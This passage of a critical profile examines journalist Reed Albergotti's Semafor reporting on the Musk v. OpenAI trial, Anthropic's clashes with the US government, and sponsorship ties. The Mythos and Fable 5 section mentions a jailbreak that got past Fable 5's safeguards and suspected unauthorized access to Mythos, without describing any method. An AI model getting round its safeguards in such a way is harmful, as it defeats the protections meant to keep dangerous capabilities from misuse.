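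Few stories from unnamed sources are checked as thoroughly as this one. Musk sued in August 2024, OpenAI published many of the founders' emails, and both men testified at a three-week trial in 2026. The useful evidence is in the emails and testimony rather than the verdict. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits.

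**The proposal and its rejection.** Emails and testimony later supported the central claim. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published that December, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company." Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the other two founders in the talks, replied that his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control" over the very advanced AI they hoped to build. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Fortune, 2026).

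However, the article got the sequence wrong. Musk made this demand in September 2017, and the others rejected it that month. The remark about Google came on January 31, 2018, when Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." By then the earlier plan had failed, and Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, his car company. Albergotti or his sources seem to have conflated two rounds of talks. The mistake is fairly small, since Musk would have been in charge either way.

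The two sides still disagree about how long Musk meant to keep control. He told the jury that his majority was supposed to shrink quickly as other investors came in, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). His 2017 email supports him, since the words "but this will change quickly" come right after the line about initial control. OpenAI left those words out of its summary of the email. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract committing him to that, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

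The court ruling also quotes private notes that make the other founders look worse than Semafor's article did. In the article, Musk makes a bid for power, loses and walks away. But in November 2017, while Brockman and Altman were assuring Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want [Musk] out." The notes show that Brockman, at least, knew they were not being honest with Musk.

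The article's passage on Musk's donations needed the most correction. Musk testified that he gave $38 million, and the court's figure is about the same. The article's $100 million matches a figure in a Musk tweet from nine days earlier, which the article quotes. The article attributes the passage to people familiar with the matter, but they may have been repeating Musk's own number. Estimates came down gradually, and in March 2024 OpenAI (2024) put the total at less than $45 million.

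His payments also did not stop when he left. According to the ruling, he gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, then paid just under $10 million toward OpenAI's rent after leaving the board. He made his last payment in September 2020. Only his large donations had ended before he left.

It is less clear what Musk had promised. The article first says that a group of backers pledged $1 billion, and later that Musk himself promised about that much. In a 2015 email that OpenAI published, Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." That is close to a personal guarantee of the full sum, though without a schedule. Musk told the jury that he had lost trust in the team and had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

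In the newsletter, Albergotti went further, writing that Musk "helped spur" OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure by withdrawing his money. The emails only partly support this. The founders, including Musk, were already discussing a for-profit company in the summer of 2017 because they expected to need billions of dollars for computing. Musk's $1 billion would have delayed the problem but probably not solved it.

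In the article, Albergotti reports that Altman took no equity in the for-profit arm, and he goes further in the opinion section, writing that Altman "does not own even a tiny piece of OpenAI." Altman has no direct stake, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate about this in 2023, according to Tech Brew.

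Reuters reported in *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (The Star, 2026) that a document shown at the trial listed Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, and the largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, a fusion power company. Some of them may have been worth much less in March 2023. Still, Albergotti accepted a flattering story too easily in concluding that for Altman "it's not about money", and he could have asked what else Altman owned.

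### Sam Bankman-Fried's investment

Musk had quarreled with Semafor before the OpenAI story appeared. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was Semafor's largest investor at launch, with about $10 million. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. When Semafor reported that Musk had invited him to keep a $100 million stake in Twitter, Musk denied it and accused the outlet of a conflict of interest.

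Ben Smith replied that Semafor had covered Bankman-Fried aggressively and disclosed his investment each time, according to Blockworks' *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder*. Semafor also said the money had not yet become equity and that Bankman-Fried had no influence over its coverage. Critics attacked Semafor for keeping the money. ProPublica, a nonprofit news outlet, decided in 2022 to return $1.6 million from Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

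Returning the money was harder for Semafor because the company had to replace it first. In January 2023, Justin Smith said Semafor planned to buy out the investment and hold the money in a separate account until the authorities decided who should get it, according to Reuters. That May, Semafor raised $19 million from investors including Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang to replace Bankman-Fried's money (Nishant, 2023). Semafor said the $10 million would go to FTX's creditors.

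The episode is fair grounds for criticizing how Semafor financed its launch, but it has little bearing on Albergotti's two scoops. Musk's own emails confirm the main claim of the OpenAI story, though he could have cited the episode as a reason to distrust it.

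## Reporting and opinion on AI companies since 2024

Since 2024, Albergotti has increasingly written about how AI companies deal with the US government. RAISE Summit, an AI conference that listed him as a speaker in 2025, describes his subject as "the intersection of technology, policy, and national security." His main scoops on that subject concern Anthropic, the AI lab that makes the Claude models, and its dispute with the Trump administration.

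### The job in 2026

The newsletter still comes out under Albergotti's name twice a week. Semafor says on its sign-up page that more than 30,000 senior technology executives read it. If that marketing figure is roughly right, many of his readers work for the companies he covers or for their competitors. Colleagues write a good part of the newsletter. In the October 23, 2026 edition, Semafor (2026) ran signed items by three other reporters, on AI shopping agents, a possible merger of Tesla and SpaceX, and genetically engineered military dogs.

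Much of the rest of Albergotti's job is interviewing. In *Semafor's best tech interviews* (2024), he looked back on 22 months of conversations with people such as the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. In 2026 he interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, according to his Semafor author page. He also appears at conferences, including HumanX in San Francisco, where his 2026 session was about "physical AI," or AI that controls robots and other machines.

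On October 7, 2026, Semafor named Albergotti its first San Francisco bureau chief and announced that he would host "Future Proof," a weekly video and podcast series about AI. Katz (2026) reported in *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast* that the guests will be executives, founders, policymakers and investors. The show's exclusive sponsor is Google Workspace with Gemini, Google's office software combined with its AI model.

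### Anthropic and the police, September 2025

On September 17, 2025, Albergotti reported that Anthropic had angered the White House by refusing to let law enforcement agencies use Claude for some work. The story, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (2025), relied on two anonymous senior officials. They said Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception to its rules on tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. The rules limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use the models.

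The refusals mattered to the contractors because, according to the officials, Claude models on Amazon's government cloud were in some cases the only top-tier models cleared for top secret work. The officials also suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, and of keeping the wording vague to allow this. Anthropic declined to comment.

The officials' suspicion about politics has the least support. Albergotti gave no example of Anthropic allowing one customer something it had refused another. He also noted that the policy had "long been in effect," which counts against the idea that the company had aimed it at this administration. He quoted no contractor. His comparison with OpenAI rests on his own interpretation of the word "unauthorized." OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals," and he reasonably took this to imply that it allowed monitoring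 that the law authorizes.

Albergotti asked in the opinion section how much control a software company should keep over a product once a government agency has bought it. He wrote that an agency that buys Microsoft Office does not have to worry about whether it is using Excel to track weapons or pencils. The maker of an AI model, by contrast, can forbid uses the agency has already paid for. The comparison explains well why officials were annoyed, but it is weaker as an argument against Anthropic in particular, since he had just reported that other AI providers restrict surveillance too. The article has no Room for Disagreement section, so nobody argues that a company may refuse to help with surveillance it thinks wrong.

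He ended by predicting that Anthropic's politics could eventually hurt its government business, and they soon did. Around the same time, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of "fearmongering." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in October with a long post about "inaccurate claims." In early 2026, talks over the Pentagon's use of Claude in classified settings broke down. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) recounts that the government then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

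When the Pentagon dispute became public, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited Semafor's story as an early sign of it. The credit is fair, because later events confirm that Anthropic's usage limits did anger people in Washington. The claim that Anthropic had refused particular police contractors still rests on the two officials, and the fight with the Pentagon was partly about a different use, autonomous weapons.

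### The limits on Mythos and Fable, June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to selected companies so they could repair their own security. Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding software flaws. In June, the company began selling the public a version with added safeguards, called Fable 5. A few days later, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict both models to US nationals, which would also have locked out many of its employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

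Albergotti published two articles about this within a day. The first, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), came out shortly after midnight and reported the order, its timing and Anthropic's objection. The government said it had found a jailbreak, a way for users to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not serious enough to justify such a drastic step. Other reporting, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), supports the basic facts.

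In the same article, Albergotti predicted that if the order was real policy and not revenge for the Pentagon dispute, other labs would face the same restrictions, and developing the most powerful models would become unprofitable and perhaps illegal. He put this under "The News," though it is analysis that depends on an uncertain premise. His second article, published that evening, weakened the prediction by reporting reasons for the order that applied only to Anthropic.

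That second article, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), was the scoop. One person familiar with the matter said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti acknowledged that it was unclear which organization had used the model, how it had gained access, or how the White House had found out.

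The people involved gave different accounts of the reason. Sacks wrote on X that the government had been warned about the Fable 5 jailbreak, that Amodei had refused to fix it, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. That doesn't rule out Chinese access as a reason, since officials could have suspected it without telling the company. Semafor called Sacks an adviser to Trump, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he had already left the administration, so his post isn't quite an official account.

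The order itself is well established, and both sides openly discussed the jailbreak as the reason for it. The claim of a Chinese connection comes from one unnamed source, and nobody named in the story confirmed it. It could still be true, because a suspicion of espionage is the sort of thing a government would keep from the company and the public, but that secrecy also makes the claim hard for readers to check.

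A second claim in the article has better support. A person close to the White House said that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had told the government about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in touch with the administration. Amazon's spokesperson replied that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Albergotti credited The Information with first reporting Jassy's contact with the White House, so at least two outlets reported it. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reported that by the following Monday Anthropic's staff were due to meet senior White House officials.

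He covered other attempts to influence AI policy that spring. In one story, he reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had derailed an executive order from Trump that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. In another, he reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was going to Congress to meet leaders of both parties and Senator Bernie Sanders while his company prepared a policy framework. An order on the subject existed by mid-June, when Albergotti described a "recent" one that told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release.

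### His views on AI safety and regulation

Albergotti has followed the AI safety movement since soon after ChatGPT's release. Albergotti (2024) recalled in his March 8, 2024 newsletter that he had covered the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had tried to rein in the technology. The same day he published his fullest statement on the subject, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024).

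In the column, Albergotti wanted to keep the term "AI safety" narrow. It once referred to catastrophic dangers such as human extinction, but by 2024 companies and officials also used it for biased algorithms, privacy and the ethnic mix of the people in AI-generated pictures. He argued that no agency or profession can watch for every effect of AI, and that the people trying to prevent an accidental nuclear war or a homemade bioweapon should not also have to supervise the diversity of image generators. He compared the broad definition to asking the federal workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He also feared that mixing the issues would drag the catastrophic ones into partisan politics.

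Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a proposed AI bill of rights, gave the opposing view. She said that safety work at universities and technology companies had always covered a broad set of harms, and that the British government had recently tried to narrow its scope. She added that action against harm to teenagers' mental health, fraud against old people and surveillance of workers had some support from both parties, which answers part of Albergotti's worry about politics.

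Albergotti makes a better case for dividing up the work than for changing the vocabulary. Giving different problems to different experts is sensible, but their work can still share one name, just as aircraft inspectors and food inspectors both work on safety. His sources also lean one way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, and Anthony Aguirre, whose institute works on the same danger, both wanted more precise terms, and both had a stake in keeping attention on their own cause. Still, Albergotti gave Nelson real space to reply, more than Anthropic's defenders got in the 2025 and 2026 articles.

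In the same column, Albergotti wrote that AI is, at its core, automation, and that truly intelligent software might come one day but had not yet. But by June 2026, after the order on Mythos, he was emphasizing that nobody understands how the models really work, "not even Anthropic," and that every model has been jailbroken. (He called the study of models' inner workings "observability research"; researchers usually call it interpretability.) Inspectors can make a factory machine safe because engineers know what it will do. If nobody can be certain how a model will behave, comparing it to earlier automation is much less reassuring than it was in 2024.

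He drew two possible conclusions from this. If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said, Fable 5 might be as well, since someone would eventually get past its safeguards. If Anthropic was wrong about the danger, the government was overreacting and could hurt the United States in its technology race with China. Albergotti held Anthropic partly responsible for the overreaction because it was the leading lobbyist for taking AI's dangers seriously and, he wrote, "the government was listening." The piece again has no opposing section.

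One reply is that a warning can be sincere and correct even if officials respond to it badly. Anthropic's researchers seem to mean what they say. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its teams, said in a personal capacity that the company's more senior employees were more worried. Fortune (2026) reported both statements. The statements do not show that the risk is that high, but they make it harder to treat the company's warnings as mere lobbying.

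In these signed columns, Albergotti doesn't give a probability of catastrophe or take an overall position on whether one is likely. He takes some catastrophic risks seriously enough to want specialists working on them, but he doubts particular claims of danger. The columns are not enough evidence to call him a believer in AI doom or a denier of it.

His opinions on business and policy are easier to identify from their headlines and summary lines. He thought the Musk v. Altman trial showed "the worst side" of the men running important technology companies. He wrote that AI had become so useful, compared with its risks, that companies had already lost control of it at work. He thought Anthropic, then raising $65 billion, risked growing either too fast or too slowly. He opposed a software tax that California's governor had floated because it could make things harder for software companies. His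 author page lists these pieces alongside other people's opinions. Microsoft's Suleyman, for example, argues there that cheap models trained on the output of better ones are a shortcut that eventually fails. Microsoft builds its own models, so it has an interest in customers believing him.

The Semafor newsletter is more skeptical of regulation than the 2024 column was. In October 2026, after OpenAI's models had helped find bugs that left most of the internet open to attack, the opening essay blamed human complacency, not AI. A researcher had discovered that type of bug in 2004, and the organization responsible for the software had put off dealing with it. Technology always gets better, according to the essay, "and no policy or regulation will change that." The essay is unsigned, so it is safer to attribute this opinion to the newsletter than to Albergotti. The claim is also too sweeping,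 because four months earlier he had reported on a government order that led a company to take its two best models off the market overnight.

### Sponsors, advisers and access

Albergotti covers Google, which also pays for his show. Such arrangements are common. The Information, his former employer, launched its own weekly AI show in September 2026 with a sponsor for the whole first season, according to Axios' *The Information bets bigger on video with new AI show* (2026). A sponsor does not necessarily influence what a host says, but an exclusive sponsor is harder to replace than one of several, and the host has more reason to think about it.

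Semafor's visible safeguard is labeling. The October 23 newsletter promoted an episode of another Semafor podcast in which Ben Smith, the editor-in-chief, interviewed a Google marketing executive at Google's headquarters. A note described the episode as "commercial content" from Semafor's Brand Studio, made with Google. Semafor therefore disclosed the advertising but did not keep its newsroom separate from it, since the head of the newsroom conducted the interview that Google paid for. The arrangement for "Future Proof" is different. Google sponsors a journalist's program, and Katz's report does not describe Google as a co-producer.

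Events tie Semafor to the industry more closely than the podcast does. Roush (2026) noted in *Semafor is expanding into Silicon Valley* that the company raised $30 million in January 2026 to expand, and has concentrated on conferences for what its chief executive calls "global decision makers." It then announced "Silicon Valley & The World," a two-day conference in November 2026 led by Albergotti and the newsroom. The co-chairs of its advisory board include Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Ruth Porat of Google. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, are members. Semafor says the board helps shape the conference's "strategic direction and engagement."

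Semafor's wording about an older conference, World Economy, is more worrying. It says the event's advisers, a separate group led by financiers, help shape "our convening and editorial direction." This probably refers to the topics on stage, and it doesn't show that any adviser has influenced a news story. But Semafor calls its conferences "live journalism," so it can't easily claim that their editorial direction is separate from its journalism.

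Reporters have a practical reason to stay close to executives. Executives know things that nobody else does, and an interview puts their claims on the record. Suleyman, for example, admitted to Albergotti that Microsoft was behind in AI, though he added that the race had barely begun. But a reporter who needs the next interview has a reason to go easy in the current one. The planned guest list for "Future Proof" also leaves out most of the people who would contradict an executive, such as employees, outside researchers and customers.

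The clearest sign of softness in Albergotti's work is the 2023 article that accepted too readily that money did not motivate Altman. He has since been harder on the labs, sharply criticizing Anthropic in both 2025 and 2026 and saying little in favor of either side in the Musk trial. His scoops also did not depend on friendly interviews with executives. Anthropic declined to comment on the first story and responded to the second through a spokesperson, whom any reporter could have called.

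Those scoops did depend on another kind of access. Officials supplied the first, and unnamed sources for the second helped explain the government's actions. A reporter who covers national security needs such people to keep talking to him as much as he needs executives to, and readers can't learn about that dependence from a sponsorship label. In 2025 Albergotti largely adopted the officials' complaint in his opinion section. In 2026 he called the government's order a possible overreaction, so he was not simply taking its side.

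None of this tests the arrangement with Google, because the Anthropic stories came out before "Future Proof" existed and Anthropic does not sponsor the show. A tough story about Gemini, or a tough interview with a Google executive, would be much better evidence.
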